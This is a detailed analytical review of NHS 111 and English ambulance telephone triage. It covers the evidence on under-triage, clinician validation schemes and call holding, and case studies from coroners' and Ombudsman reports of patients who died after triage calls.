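Among people who went to an emergency department, those whom NHS 111 had directed to primary care or self-care were more than twice as likely to need admission as those it had told to go. This is because the two groups went for different reasons. People told to go may do so with a minor injury such as a sprained ankle, while people told to see a GP or stay at home are more likely to go only after getting worse or because a GP has sent them. When the calculation includes everyone who rang, admission rates fall as expected from the ambulance group down to the primary care and self-care group.

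In the study, 18.2% of adults in the self-care category went to an emergency department, usually within about an hour. This category includes people who ended the call before getting any advice. The later study of children by Lewis and colleagues reports the two groups separately. Only 2.7% of children whose parents got self-care advice went to an emergency department, compared with 28.7% of those whose parents ended the call early. The combined figure is 17%, very close to the adult figure, so most of the adults who went to an emergency department had probably ended the call early rather than ignored advice to stay at home.

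*Use of emergency departments by children and young people following telephone triage* (Kumar, Husk and colleagues, 2024) found a similarly low figure in one year of calls about under-18s in the same region. After home-care advice, 601 of 26,389 calls (2.3%) led to an emergency department visit within 24 hours.

They also recorded who had decided on each visit. A GP or another health professional had referred about a quarter of the children who went to an emergency department after being advised to use primary care, and hospitals admitted 41% of those referred. NHS 111 may well have triaged these children correctly, since it sent them to a GP, who examined them and found that they needed to go to hospital. A study that counts every such admission as under-triage could therefore record correct triage as an error.

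### How the advice affects its own score

Advice also distorts the comparison between call handlers and clinicians. The clinician spoke to the patient last, so the clinician's advice had more influence on who went to hospital. If a clinician rated a call as an emergency, the patient probably went to an emergency department, and the visit counted as evidence that the clinician was right.

Among callers whom clinicians rated as needing care within two hours, 46% went to an emergency department, compared with 21% of callers who got the same rating from call handlers. Some of this gap must reflect patients doing what the clinician told them. Admission is a better test because a hospital doctor has to agree that the patient needs a bed. Hospitals admitted 18% of the callers rated by clinicians and 9% of those rated by call handlers.

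The same problem can hide under-triage, because a wrongly reassured patient who recovers at home counts as correctly triaged. The true sensitivity of clinicians and call handlers may therefore be lower than published.

The effect of triage advice on callers' behaviour is hard to measure. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* reports that in Bradford, 21% of adults who completed triage went to an emergency department within 72 hours, compared with 7.2% of those who hung up before anyone answered. Some of those who hung up were presumably less ill. Callers also don't always follow the advice. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* reports that in London, only 42% of those whom NHS 111 sent to an emergency department went there first, and 34% had no further contact with any service in the data.

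Patients can also get worse after a reasonable decision. Suppose a nurse tells a mother to keep her feverish son at home but to take him to hospital if he becomes drowsy. He becomes drowsy six hours later and she takes him in. The nurse's advice worked, but the linked record looks the same as that of a child whose drowsiness the nurse missed. In Kumar and colleagues' study, about half of the visits after home-care advice came in a later wave, typically 17 hours after the call. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether these children had become sicker or had been waiting for care elsewhere.

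Admission is an imperfect sign of need. In Sexton and colleagues' study, 59% of admitted patients went home within a day. A hospital may admit an older person because nobody is at home to look after them, while an emergency department can treat a severe asthma attack and discharge the patient. The department's urgency grade avoids some of these problems, but it depends on the judgement of whoever assesses the patient on arrival. It was also missing for 14% of those who attended.

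The selection of calls also affects the result. Sexton and colleagues could study only calls that reached a clinician for a second assessment. This excluded the obvious emergencies, which include many of the call handlers' clearest successes and would have raised their measured sensitivity. It also excluded most callers whom the handlers advised to care for themselves, and any serious illness missed in that group would have lowered it. The 94.1% figure therefore applies to the calls that handlers passed to clinicians, and is weak evidence of their safety across the whole of NHS 111.

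### What routine linkage would need

Much of the data needed for these checks already exists. NHS Digital's *Data Provision Notice For NHS 111 Pathways NHS Number Collection* (2017) required every provider using NHS Pathways to add the NHS number to the call data it already submitted. Earlier attempts to match calls to hospital records without the number had worked very poorly. One purpose of the change was to find and modify the parts of the program most likely to cause under-triage.

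The data specification includes every question and answer, separate results for the call handler and the clinician, and a marker showing whether either overrode the program. Analysts could use these fields to repeat Sexton and colleagues' comparison across England, at least for clinicians who use NHS Pathways. For clinicians who use other software, such as Odyssey, providers would have to supply the clinician's result separately.

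The resulting national statistics, *Emergency Department (ED) attendance following Pathways NHS111 calls England, 2018*, were much narrower. They covered only callers whom NHS 111 had advised to go to an emergency department, and they contained no data on symptoms. They can show how many people took the advice and how many of those needed admission, but not under-triage, because they leave out everyone sent to a GP, a pharmacist or home.

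A useful system would start with all callers and put those who hung up in a separate group. It would keep both triage results with their times, and follow patients through GP, ambulance, hospital and death records. Providers would also have to record the advice reliably, as it was missing from two-thirds of the London records. Ambulance services would need to record far more NHS numbers than they did in CUREd.

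It would also have to work quickly. The children's calls that Lewis and colleagues analysed were at least eight years old when the results appeared in 2025. London Ambulance Service's *PHED Data Summary of Key Findings* (2019) describes a project that linked 775,018 records across 13 emergency departments. The linkage was feasible but took a long time to set up, and the worst delays were in information governance, the process of approving the use of patients' data. CUREd needed a legal exemption from the duty of confidentiality because asking millions of patients for consent was impractical.

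If linkage were fast enough, providers could use it to choose which calls to audit. Kumar and colleagues suggest starting with patients who arrive at hospital late and seriously ill. In their data, 73 visits in a year followed home-care advice and ended in admission, few enough for a clinician to listen to every call. The reviewer should hear these calls mixed with calls about children who stayed well, without knowing which are which, because warning signs are much easier to hear once you know the child was admitted.

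## Clinician review of ambulance and emergency department dispositions

Validation, a clinician's review of an ambulance or emergency department disposition, mainly corrects over-triage because it covers only patients with an urgent result. The clinician can still find some under-triage and move a patient waiting for a slower ambulance up to a faster one.

### Which calls wait, and for how long

English ambulance services sort emergencies into four main categories, whether the call comes through 999 or NHS 111. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026) sets the response standards and review rules. The category labels come from NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2025).

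| Category | Response standard | Review before an ambulance goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1: life-threatening | Average 7 minutes, 90% within 15 | None |
| 2: emergency | Average 18 minutes, 90% within 40 | Approved types of call, normally for up to 15 minutes |
| 3: urgent | 90% within 2 hours | Nearly all types of call, no fixed limit |
| 4: less urgent | 90% within 3 hours | Nearly all types of call, no fixed limit |

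A clinician called a navigator first reads the call record and decides whether a telephone assessment might change the response. If so, a clinician rings the patient and goes through the symptoms again with decision software. The Emergency Call Prioritisation Advisory Group, which sets the category for each disposition, also decides which category 2 calls are suitable for this review.

If a call about a burned arm becomes category 2 at 8pm, dispatchers can hold it until 8.05 for the navigator and until 8.15 for the second clinician. It then returns to its original place in the dispatch list, although a navigator may leave it in the queue if nobody has started the assessment and staffing and local rules allow. Ambulance services that declare themselves under extreme pressure can extend the two periods to 10 and 30 minutes. When demand is high, services may also review category 2 calls that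 the advisory group has excluded.

The clinician can confirm the ambulance, change its category, refer the patient elsewhere or end the call with advice. An upgrade made with the software restarts the response clock. If a patient waits 50 minutes in category 3, is then upgraded to category 2 and an ambulance arrives 15 minutes later, the official response time is 15 minutes and excludes the time lost to under-triage. NHS England counts upgrades separately but combines confirmed ambulances with downgraded ones, and none of its validation counts covers what happened to the patient afterwards.

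Local practice can differ from the national rules. At the South East Coast Ambulance Service, dispatchers must send a free ambulance even if the call is still awaiting review, according to its staff training slides, *C2 Segmentation Training* (2025). Navigators there must also consider how many clinicians are on shift before they accept a call, so two patients with the same symptoms may get different treatment on different nights. In Wales, which began piloting new categories in July 2025, one of the new "Rapid Clinical Screening" codes covers conditions that used to be in the most urgent category (Swinburn, 2026).

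### Nurses and paramedics on "non-serious" 999 calls

Clinician review is much older than the current categories. In 1998 and 1999, nurses and paramedics in ambulance control rooms in London and the West Midlands assessed callers whose problems call takers had classed as "non-serious". *Computer assisted assessment and advice for "non-serious" 999 ambulance service callers* (Dale, Higgins and colleagues, 2003) compared 635 of these calls with 611 that had no extra assessment. Ambulances set off as usual in both groups, so a wrong decision put patients in little danger.

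The clinicians judged that 330 of the 635 patients (52%) did not need an emergency ambulance. Hospitals admitted 30 of these 330 patients. The clinicians may still have been right about these 30, because a patient can need a hospital bed and still travel safely by car. For similar calls, the odds of deciding against an ambulance were 28% higher for nurses than for paramedics.

*Safety of telephone consultation for “non-serious” emergency ambulance service patients* describes how an expert panel then looked for unsafe decisions among the 330 cases. The panel had enough records to judge 239, and a majority agreed with the original decision in 231 of those. After reviewing the other eight again, the panel concluded that two patients had needed an ambulance within 14 minutes, though neither patient's life would have been at risk without one. The call transcripts suggested that the clinician had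 given both callers the right advice but then entered the wrong result in the software.

This was a more careful search for harm than any of the later schemes made, but finding no life-threatening errors in 239 patients is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 80. The panel could not judge the other 91 patients, more than a quarter of the group. The researchers called for a trial large enough to detect rare harm. Two of them had a financial interest in the Plain Software Company, for which they worked as clinical consultants.

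A later trial tested the idea without sending an ambulance first. *The costs and benefits of managing some low-priority 999 ambulance calls* (Turner, Snooks and colleagues, 2006) followed 1,766 calls that three ambulance services passed to NHS Direct nurses. The nurses returned two-thirds of them to the ambulance services. Only a quarter of the returned calls needed a 999 response. The rest went back for transport or other non-clinical reasons, which suggests that deciding a patient does not need an emergency ambulance is easier than arranging other care.

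The researchers also checked 1,552 cases for dangerous delays and found four, about 1 in 390, in which a later ambulance may have made a clinical difference. The ambulance services had already placed these 1,552 cases in the lowest priority group.

### GPs checking emergency department referrals

Review can be safer for patients whom NHS 111 sends to an emergency department, because they can usually set off without waiting for anyone. *Potential for advice from doctors to reduce the number of patients referred* (Anderson and Roland, 2015) describes placing four experienced GPs in the NHS 111 call centre for Cambridgeshire and Peterborough on evenings and weekends from September to December 2014. When triage directed a caller to an emergency department, the call handler told them to expect a GP's call, but to go to hospital anyway if none came within 30 minutes or the symptoms got worse.

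The GPs reviewed 1,474 referrals and agreed with 400 (27%). They directed 589 patients to an out-of-hours GP clinic and 76 to a minor injuries unit, and recommended self-care or another alternative to the other 409. They changed 73% of the referrals, almost the same as the share of callbacks that nurses downgraded in Sexton and colleagues' study. The GPs could often see the patient's medical record, which may explain some of the changes.

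Anderson and Roland did not know where any of the patients went afterwards, or whether some of those the GPs diverted had a serious illness. The 30-minute rule protected patients whose callback was late, but not those whom a GP wrongly reassured. The published categories do not include an upgrade to an ambulance, so the study cannot show whether the GPs found any patients whose urgency had been rated too low.

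The financial case is also weak. The GPs cost £41,416, and Anderson and Roland estimated that emergency departments could have saved £52,528 if every patient had followed the new advice, which is £11,112 more than the GPs cost. But 665 patients were supposed to go to a clinic or minor injuries unit instead, so there is no net saving if those visits cost more than about £17 each.

### The South East Coast Ambulance project

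Between 20 December 2014 and 24 February 2015, the South East Coast Ambulance Service held ambulance calls from NHS 111 so that paramedics could reassess them. Neither its board nor the bodies that paid for the service knew the full details. Under the colour codes then in use, Red 1 calls were immediately life-threatening and Red 2 calls were serious. Both had an eight-minute target, while Green 2 calls had a 30-minute target. Paramedics were given up to 10 extra minutes to ring Red 2 patients and up to 20 extra minutes to ring Green 2 patients. Calls made directly to 999 were exempt, so patients could wait longer if their family had called 111 instead.

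The regulator later required an independent review of harm. Carson (2016), in *Patient Impact Review*, gives the results of the reassessments:

| Final result | Red 2 calls | Green 2 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded | 9 (0.1%) | 80 (0.7%) |
| Same priority | 6,496 (67.6%) | 7,440 (67.7%) |
| Downgraded | 1,625 (16.9%) | 676 (6.2%) |
| Closed by telephone | 1,486 (15.5%) | 2,793 (25.4%) |
| Total | 9,616 | 10,989 |

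For every call they upgraded, the paramedics downgraded or closed about 74. Some calls in the "same priority" row got no real review, because the paramedics could not reach the caller and so kept the original priority.

Carson counts the 89 upgrades as a possible benefit. The 80 Green 2 patients probably did benefit, since their target response time fell from 30 minutes to eight. The case for a benefit is weaker for the nine Red 2 patients, who appeared to be in cardiac arrest or close to it. Their target was already eight minutes, and the project had allowed dispatchers to delay sending their ambulance. Unless every ambulance was busy, sending one immediately might have helped them more than the upgrade did.

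Among calls that kept their priority, dispatchers took longer to alert an ambulance for NHS 111 patients than for 999 callers. The typical time was 6 minutes 9 seconds compared with 55 seconds for Red 2 calls, and 13 minutes 31 seconds compared with 1 minute 10 seconds for Green 2 calls.

Carson found no evidence of harm, but could not exclude it for one stroke patient, whose ambulance the project delayed by 11 minutes. By the time of the scan, the patient had too much irreversible damage for clot-dissolving drugs. Carson could not determine whether the treatment or outcome would have been different without the delay.

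To look for harm, the review team read the dispatch records of the 166 NHS 111 calls with the longest waits. They also examined 25 incident reports, consulted hospital medical directors about three patients, and sought the views of staff, MPs and patient groups. These methods could have missed a good deal. Dispatch records show how long a patient waited but seldom what happened next, and the ambulance service had no death records for most patients. The check of long waits covered only calls that had kept their original priority, so it left out all 4,279 calls that the paramedics closed by telephone, where a wrong decision could have left the patient without an ambulance. An error in that group would have been found only if someone reported it, and families had no way of knowing that the service had changed its rules.

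The original plan included interviews with patients who had waited too long. The team dropped these partly because more than 300,000 people had called during the project, memories would have faded, and some families might have found the questions distressing. The concern about families was reasonable, but the number of callers was a poor reason, because only 20,605 calls were in the project and researchers can draw a random sample from a group of any size. Without the interviews, the finding of no harm is based largely on an absence of complaints.

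NHS England's current rules forbid ambulance services from putting calls in a separate review queue just because they came from NHS 111.

### Reviewing category 2 calls

The current category 2 scheme began in the winter of 2022–23. In December 2022, the average wait for a category 2 ambulance exceeded an hour and a half, five times the standard. Ambulance services in London and the West Midlands started phoning some of these patients while they waited. According to Pulse's *Some ambulance callers to be told to see their GP instead*, strokes and heart attacks still got an immediate response, while clinicians could review problems of widely varying severity, such as burns, headaches and diabetes. Nearly half the calls they reviewed ended with advice or a referral to another service. Clinicians moved some other patients up to category 1, but NHS England did not say how many.

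By July 2023 NHS England was ready to extend the scheme, and told HSJ (2023), a trade journal for health managers, that the scheme had cut ambulance journeys by 4% with no adverse incidents. About 40% of category 2 calls were suitable for review. Ambulance services in London, the South West and the East Midlands kept sending the first available ambulance, which sometimes arrived before the clinician had finished the review. The West Midlands service had begun to delay some ambulances by up to 23 minutes to give clinicians time to finish.

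Clinicians therefore assessed at most 40% of patients. If the 4% refers to category 2 journeys, and about half of completed reviews ended without an ambulance, clinicians completed a review for about 8% of category 2 calls, or one in five of the eligible 40%.

NHS England did not explain how it had looked for adverse incidents. If it relied on incident reports, it could find only those in which somebody had connected a bad outcome with the earlier call. A man whom a clinician refers to his GP might collapse the next day, and the crew who attend him might not know that he had been in the ambulance queue. SECAmb's staff had to send national teams weekly figures on eligible calls, completed reviews and their results, but these included no separate measure of harm.

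In 2025 an MP asked what assessment the government had made of a national roll-out of the London and West Midlands pilots, and the health minister answered, "No such assessment has been made" (Smyth (2025), in *Ambulance Services*). The roll-out was already well under way. The East of England Ambulance Service's *Changing our response to C2 calls* (2023) had announced the service's own version in September 2023, with improved patient safety among the expected benefits.

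Ambulance services are now under pressure to close more calls by telephone. In March 2026 Smyth described plans to close a larger share of category 2 incidents this way and to have clinicians review all category 3 and 4 calls. Between April and August 2025, the share of incidents resolved without sending anyone ranged from 8.5% to 21.7% across services, and NHS England wants to narrow that gap. Without data on patients' health, nobody can tell whether the service at 21.7% is good at finding alternatives or closes too many calls. Ministers already treat closure as an achievement. Smyth told Parliament that the East of England service had "successfully redirected" 121,305 emergency calls in 2025, meaning that the patient went into another form of care without the usual ambulance.

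### Freed ambulances and delayed patients

The argument for validation is that an ambulance sent to a minor burn is unavailable for a stroke. When nearly every ambulance is busy, even a small fall in journeys can noticeably shorten the queue. The seven paramedics interviewed for *Paramedics' perceptions and experiences of NHS 111* complained of unwarranted ambulance calls and inaccurate priorities. Validation can also help the patients under review, because a clinician may phone them long before an ambulance arrives and notice that they are getting worse.

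However, a patient who needs an ambulance may get one later because of the hold, or not at all if the clinician makes a mistake. NHS England replies that nobody loses their place in the queue. That is a good answer when the queue is long. In December 2022, a 15-minute hold would not have delayed most category 2 patients, because no ambulance was free to send. But the average wait had fallen to about 29 minutes by May 2026, so more patients could have had an ambulance within the 15 minutes. If services ever return to the 18-minute standard, which NHS England's *Urgent and emergency care plan 2025/26* (2025) reports they had not met for over five years, a full hold would take up most of that time.

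Holding calls for review is therefore more dangerous when ambulances are free than on the busiest nights, when few are. SECAmb's rule deals with this sensibly, because a free ambulance leaves at once and the clinician can continue the review while it travels. But some crews will set off for patients who turn out not to need them.

That rule would not prevent wrongly closed calls, and nobody has published a count of them for the category 2 scheme. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance* linked ambulance calls about suspected COVID-19 to later deaths and organ support. Of 2,000 patients who did not get an ambulance, 70 (3.5%) died or needed organ support within 30 days. Researchers could use the same method to follow patients whose ambulance a clinician cancelled, and compare their outcomes with those of similar patients whose ambulance arrived before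 the review began.

Ambulance services could start more simply by counting how many of these patients ring back. *Call Rates, Acuity and Outcomes Across Deprivation Quintiles* (Wilson, 2026) used NHS numbers to find repeat calls in Yorkshire. In the most deprived fifth of areas, 15% of calls were followed by another within 72 hours, the highest share of any group. These areas also had the highest share of calls closed by telephone, 14.8% compared with 12.1% in the least deprived. The repeat-call figures include patients who had already seen a crew or been to hospital, so they do not show how many telephone closures were mistakes. The service could run the same count on only the calls closed by telephone, and have a clinician listen to the first call of each patient who later needed an emergency ambulance.

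## What coroners, the Ombudsman and NHS investigators found after deaths

After some deaths, investigators listen to the triage call and work out what each person knew when making decisions. These inquiries cover very few patients, but they can often explain why a patient died after a non-urgent result, whereas linked records can usually show only that the death occurred.

### What each inquiry can establish

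A coroner's inquest establishes the medical cause of death and how the person came to die. The coroner may conclude that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the death. Organisations that receive a prevention of future deaths report have 56 days to say what they will do, or why they will do nothing.

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman investigates complaints about the NHS in England. Its report *An avoidable death of a three-year-old child from sepsis* (2014) explains that investigators compare what happened with what should have happened, decide whether the gap amounts to "service failure", and then ask whether it caused an injustice. NHS organisations also carry out root cause analyses to find the conditions that led staff to make a mistake, rather than to assign blame.

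None of these inquiries can show how often triage fails. In 2019, HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* counted 11 prevention of future deaths reports since 2015 in which coroners had raised concerns about NHS Pathways. The software was then triaging 16 million patients a year. These figures don't give a meaningful failure rate, because many relevant deaths never lead to such a report.

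According to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Learning from mistakes*, the coroner decided against an inquest into Sam Morrish's death after hearing from a hospital consultant who did not yet know about the failures in Sam's earlier care. The NHS stopped its first investigation into William Mead's death because the cause seemed natural, and restarted it only after the inquest found missed opportunities.

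The cases are also a biased sample of clinicians' work. If a nurse upgrades a call and the patient lives, no coroner hears about it, so the cases include many of the clinicians' failures and almost none of their successes. They can show how a clinician came to miss something, but not whether supervision does more good than harm.

### William Mead

William was 12 months old when he died of sepsis on 14 December 2014. He had been coughing since September, and GPs had seen him several times. On Friday 12 December his temperature was 40°C. The GP found nothing that seemed to need hospital treatment, but did not measure his heart rate. NHS England's *Root Cause Analysis Investigation Report* (2016) concludes that the GP should have referred him, because William would already have had pneumonia.

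The next day William was vomiting more and seemed more tired. His mother, Melissa, rang NHS 111 at about 4pm, and the call handler chose the vomiting pathway. The call lasted 14 minutes, and several of her answers did not fit a plain yes or no:

| Question | What William's mother said | What the call handler did |
|---|---|---|
| Is he fighting for every breath? | No, but his breathing was "slightly more labored"; he had an inhaler and had coughed for weeks | Did not probe enough |
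| Is he limp or floppy? | Not floppy, but limp; his arm flopped down if you picked it up | Did not probe |
| Has he been crying for over an hour? | For 45 minutes; he was calmer now and "just staring into space" | Recorded "no" |
| Does he have abdominal pain? | Nothing that clearly meant yes | Recorded "no", which led to a six-hour result; "yes" would have led to two hours |

The disposition was a consultation with a health professional within six hours. The investigators considered each recorded answer acceptable, but they criticised the call handler for not asking more about William's breathing and limpness, and for failing to recognise that the call was complex and fetch a clinician. William could be heard crying throughout, and a clinician might have recognised the sound of a child in distress.

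NHS Pathways also gave call handlers no way to record a sudden fall in temperature, which can be a sign of sepsis. William had been feverish for a day and a half, but his temperature was now lower than expected. The program asked only about fevers that had lasted three days or come back after three days.

An out-of-hours GP rang back at 6.52pm, well within the six hours. By then William was in bed and seemed peaceful. The GP could not see the records of William's earlier appointments, but William's mother told him about Friday's visit. The GP asked whether she would like to bring William to the clinic. She asked for his professional opinion, and he advised letting William sleep. He did not recognise the significance of the fall in temperature, and the investigators thought many GPs would have missed it too. He told her to ring back if she was worried, but did not say what to look for. She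 found William not breathing at about 8.30 the next morning.

The callback was on time, so the official figures would count it as a success. But the crying had stopped, so the GP had less information than the call handler had almost three hours earlier. The investigators thought a GP who rang within two hours would have heard the crying and probably recognised that William needed urgent help. That is plausible but uncertain, and they acknowledged that a two-hour result might not have produced a callback within two hours.

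They also thought the GP might have insisted on seeing William if he had been able to see the records. But the GPs at William's own practice, who had the records and examined him in person, also missed the pneumonia.

NHS England (2016) responded with changes to the program and to the role of clinicians. Call handlers would ask whether severely ill young children had cold hands or feet. A baby under one who was cool, cold or clammy would be sent at least to an emergency department within an hour. For children aged one to five, the program would give call handlers more help with the question about confusion, and a positive answer would lead to urgent primary care within two hours. NHS England also planned to send more complex calls to clinicians, share more records and look into asking callers about recent contact with the NHS.

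The confusion question might have helped William, who was staring into space. The new rule for babies would not have applied to him, because he had turned one 16 days before the call. None of these first changes added a question about whether a high temperature had suddenly dropped, although NHS England was carrying out a wider review of the questions.

### Sam Morrish

In December 2010 a nurse at NHS Direct made a similar mistake with Sam Morrish, who was three, so the lack of clinical training at the first step may not fully explain William's death.

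Sam had been ill for about a week when his mother, Mrs Morrish, rang early one evening. A health adviser took the first details and noted dark brown blobs in his vomit. The nurse correctly chose the algorithm for vomiting in toddlers and asked whether there was blood in the vomit. Mrs Morrish described brown lumps and "glutinous" strands, which suggested blood, but the nurse recorded "no" and referred Sam to the out-of-hours service, Devon Doctors, as a non-urgent case. If she had recorded "yes", the algorithm would have sent him to an emergency department as soon as possible.

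The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman said the nurse should have chosen a more urgent result even with the wrong answer on her screen. She knew that Sam had a fever and fast, shallow breathing, and had not passed urine since mid-morning. The Ombudsman found no sign that she had applied her own reasoning to the algorithm's result. She made one error with the input and then approved the wrong output.

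The mistake also affected the next clinicians, because Devon Doctors was busy and had the case marked as non-urgent. A GP rang at 7.12pm and got no answer. The number was withheld, so Mrs Morrish could not ring back, and no doctor tried again until 9.19pm. By then she had rung the service herself and told a call handler that Sam had vomited black liquid, but the call handler did not tell a GP. Staff sent her to a treatment centre without asking a clinician, and when she arrived she had to stop a passing nurse to get help. The GP who saw Sam at 10.01pm recognised at once that his life was in danger. There were further delays in hospital, where Sam received his first dose of antibiotics about two and a half hours after they were prescribed. He died shortly after 5am. The Ombudsman concluded that he would have survived with appropriate care.

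Sam's father later compared the recording of the NHS Direct call with the nurse's computer record and found discrepancies. A clinician who reviews only the record sees the answers a colleague selected and may never learn what the caller said. This limits any supervision that relies on reading triage notes.

### Questions callers did not understand

Alexander Davidson, who was 17, became ill with abdominal pain in January 2018 and died on 26 February of sepsis caused by a complication of gallstones that had inflamed his pancreas. During the first three weeks he contacted his GP three times, had four NHS 111 assessments and went to an emergency department twice. Clinicians put his symptoms down to stress or a stomach infection, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths Alexander Davidson* (2019).

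The coroner, Laurinda Bower, found that he had struggled with the medical language in the NHS 111 questions. A teenager may not realise that a question about "soil" or "coffee ground" vomit is about blood, and the script was the same for adults and children. Bower said that call handlers could not depart from the wording. According to HSJ, NHS Pathways replied that call handlers could reword questions with the help of notes in the program. Both statements may be true, since the investigators in William Mead's case had found that trainers told call handlers not to deviate from the questions.

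The NHS 111 notes reached Alexander's patient record seven days after the call, too late for his GP to read them before his appointment. But the case is weak evidence that triage led to his death. Bower concluded that from 18 January, the day after he fell ill, he would probably have died even with treatment. The doctors who saw him also had chances to find the cause, and could examine him without the NHS 111 notes.

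The link between a triage question and a death is much stronger in the case of Roman Barr, a 22-year-old who died of an asthma attack in December 2023. NHS Pathways required the call handler to confirm whether he was "a deathly colour". His father did not understand the phrase, and explained that Roman had a darker skin tone. Roman's lips were bluish, but nobody asked about them. As a result, he was assigned a category 2 ambulance. None was available for several hours, so his family drove him to hospital, and he went into cardiac arrest on the way.

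The coroner, Linda Lee (2026), found that clearer wording would probably have put Roman in category 1, with an ambulance expected in about ten minutes even on a busy day. Lee also found that an earlier ambulance would probably have saved him. A review after his death had recommended changing the question, but the people responsible for the program's content refused. The newer asthma rule gives more weight to a deathly colour, so it is even more important that callers understand the phrase.

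The coroner mentions no clinician in the account of the family's three calls. A clinician who saw only "no" beside the question about colour would have had little reason to intervene, but one who spoke to the father could have asked about Roman's lips. Blue lips were also at issue in Theo Tuikubulau's case.

HSJ's investigation found that at least three patients died months or years after ambulance services had warned national bodies about safety problems with NHS Pathways. The services had asked for changes, which the national bodies declined to make. Some refusals may have been reasonable, but they were not due to a failure to report the problems.

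### An upgrade after the call had ended

Hollie Loraine, who was 27, rang NHS 111 at 5.22am on 30 August 2025. She said that she was suicidal and about to act, but later in the call said that she would get herself to safety. The call handler confirmed that an ambulance was arranged and the door was open, and ended the call at 5.31. NHS Pathways had given a category 3 result. A clinician reviewed the call and upgraded it. The coroner, Place (2026), considered the upgrade correct in *Hollie Loraine*. A clinician rang her at 5.40, 5.43 and 5.45, but she did not answer. The first crew arrived at 6.17 and could not revive her. Place concluded that she died by misadventure.

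The clinician recognised within minutes that the patient had been under-triaged, so by the usual measures supervision worked. The clinician knew what the patient had told the call handler but could no longer speak to her. Place was concerned that NHS Pathways gave call handlers no guidance on whether to stay on the line with someone in immediate danger, or on how to reduce the risk if they did.

NHS England replied that a caller with active suicidal intent gets at least a category 3 ambulance and an urgent review by a clinician, a system in place since 2019. Call handlers learn in training that they may sometimes need to stay on the line, and should involve a clinician if they are worried about a patient who is alone. But each ambulance service sets its own policy, because only the service knows how many other calls are waiting.

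Local demand is a good reason to allow exceptions, but a poor reason to have no national default for a caller who says she is about to end her life. If the call handler had stayed on the line, they could have brought the clinician into the conversation, though nobody can know whether that would have saved her.

### Responsibility that nobody kept

Thomas Mallinson, aged 79, had diabetes and kidney disease. He fell ill with vomiting and diarrhoea on 17 November 2024, and his wife spent four days trying to get help. The coroner, Nicholas Shaw (2025), set out what happened:

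| Day | Help sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | GP practice, then NHS 111 | No GP appointment; after a callback, an ambulance technician found normal readings and left him at home |
| Tuesday | GP practice | Telephone appointment and a prescription for diarrhoea |
| Wednesday | NHS 111 at 5.30pm, then 999 just before midnight | A GP call booked for 6.30pm never came; nor did a doctor's callback promised within two hours |
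| Thursday | GP practice, then 999 | Another telephone appointment offered; an ambulance took him to hospital gravely ill |

He died on 23 November. Shaw found that he would most likely have survived if he had reached hospital in time, and that the delay amounted to neglect.

Clinicians assessed him early in the week, before he became so weak. On Wednesday night, when he was getting worse, the system relied on a clinician phoning, but none did. The out-of-hours doctors were visiting patients and could not also triage the long list of waiting calls. The ambulance service had passed the 999 call to them and had no way of knowing they had not dealt with it.

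North West Ambulance Service (2025) replied that its responsibility ended when the out-of-hours service accepted the referral. Its 999 system alerts call handlers to contacts in the past 24 hours, but handlers are not expected to read the earlier records during an emergency call. NHS 111 has no automatic alert and relies on callers to say they have rung before. The service argued that triaging the patient again on each call would pick up any change. This works for a new symptom such as chest pain, but less well for an older man who is in danger because yesterday's symptoms have not stopped.

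A year earlier, in a report on Michael Huggon (2024), Shaw had criticised a similar chain of contacts in Cumbria, in which involving more clinicians had not led to a quicker decision. The chain included four call handlers or receptionists, a nurse and three doctors, according to the text reproduced by InquestIQ, a website that publishes coroners' findings.

Information about Mark Simpson's NHS 111 call reached his GP practice but not his GP. Simpson, who was 59, was waiting to see a heart specialist when he rang NHS 111 on 19 September 2025 and reported about seven hours of chest pain. NHS 111 advised him to ring 999 if the pain became dramatically worse or he felt breathless, and sent his practice a detailed summary. A member of staff without medical training read the summary but did not show it to a clinician or add it to his record, according to the coroner's report, *Mark Simpson* (Wilson,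 2026).

Ten days later he had an abnormal heart tracing, and on 20 October he told a practice nurse about another episode of pain. The nurse consulted a GP, but neither could have learned about the seven hours of pain from his record. He died of heart disease two days later.

The lost summary was one of several failures. A hospital consultant triaged the patient's referral in a confusing way, so it was treated as routine instead of urgent. Wilson thought an urgent appointment might have led to treatment that prevented the death. Wilson did not criticise the NHS 111 advice or say whether a clinician had given it. The advice still deserves some scrutiny, because chest pain was the complaint that nurses in Sexton and colleagues' study were most likely to upgrade.

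### Clinicians' own errors during COVID-19

In most of these cases a clinician arrived late, lacked information or never rang. *NHS 111's response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic*, by England's national safety investigation body, HSSIB, examines the deaths of four people after they or their families rang NHS 111 in March and April 2020. It describes clinicians who spoke to seriously ill patients and told them to stay at home.

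Ali, aged 66, had diabetes and high blood pressure. Clinicians returned his first two calls, one after 12 hours and the other after six, and he stayed at home both times. On his third call, the algorithm assigned a category 3 ambulance that required validation. By then he sounded breathless, and the call handler had to repeat nearly every question before turning to his wife. The clinician who rang back cancelled the ambulance and advised managing at home. Ali collapsed later that day and died.

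A GP who reviewed the recordings for HSSIB thought the system's design might have stopped the clinician from recognising how ill Ali was. The clinician said he had been assessing many patients with breathing symptoms at the time. Seeing so many ill people may have changed how ill he thought a patient had to be to need an ambulance.

Dr C, a 45-year-old with diabetes, told a clinician that he was getting worse and couldn't sleep because he "couldn't breathe properly". When the clinician asked whether he had to fight for breath, he said that his breathing was sometimes laboured, but he would not describe it as fighting. The clinician replied "That's good" and recorded "No difficulties in breathing". Five years earlier, William Mead's mother had given almost the same answer to a similar question from a call handler who had a script and no clinical training. Dr C's clinician was trained, but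 still treated an answer that ruled out only severe difficulty breathing as if it ruled out any difficulty. Muluembet Yohanes also received home-care advice from a clinician who had heard the important facts.

The other two cases are harder to judge. Vincenzo, aged 62, also had diabetes. A clinician advised him to stay at home, but the provider had not recorded the call. Patrick, aged 60, had multiple sclerosis. His partner said NHS 111 told him to stay at home, but no recordings were available and the providers could not confirm all of his conversations.

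The separate COVID-19 telephone service was part of the problem. Its algorithm did not account for other illnesses, and it passed callers to a clinician only if they were so ill that they had stopped all their usual activities. The main NHS 111 service was supposed to send people with conditions such as diabetes to a clinician, but did not always do so.

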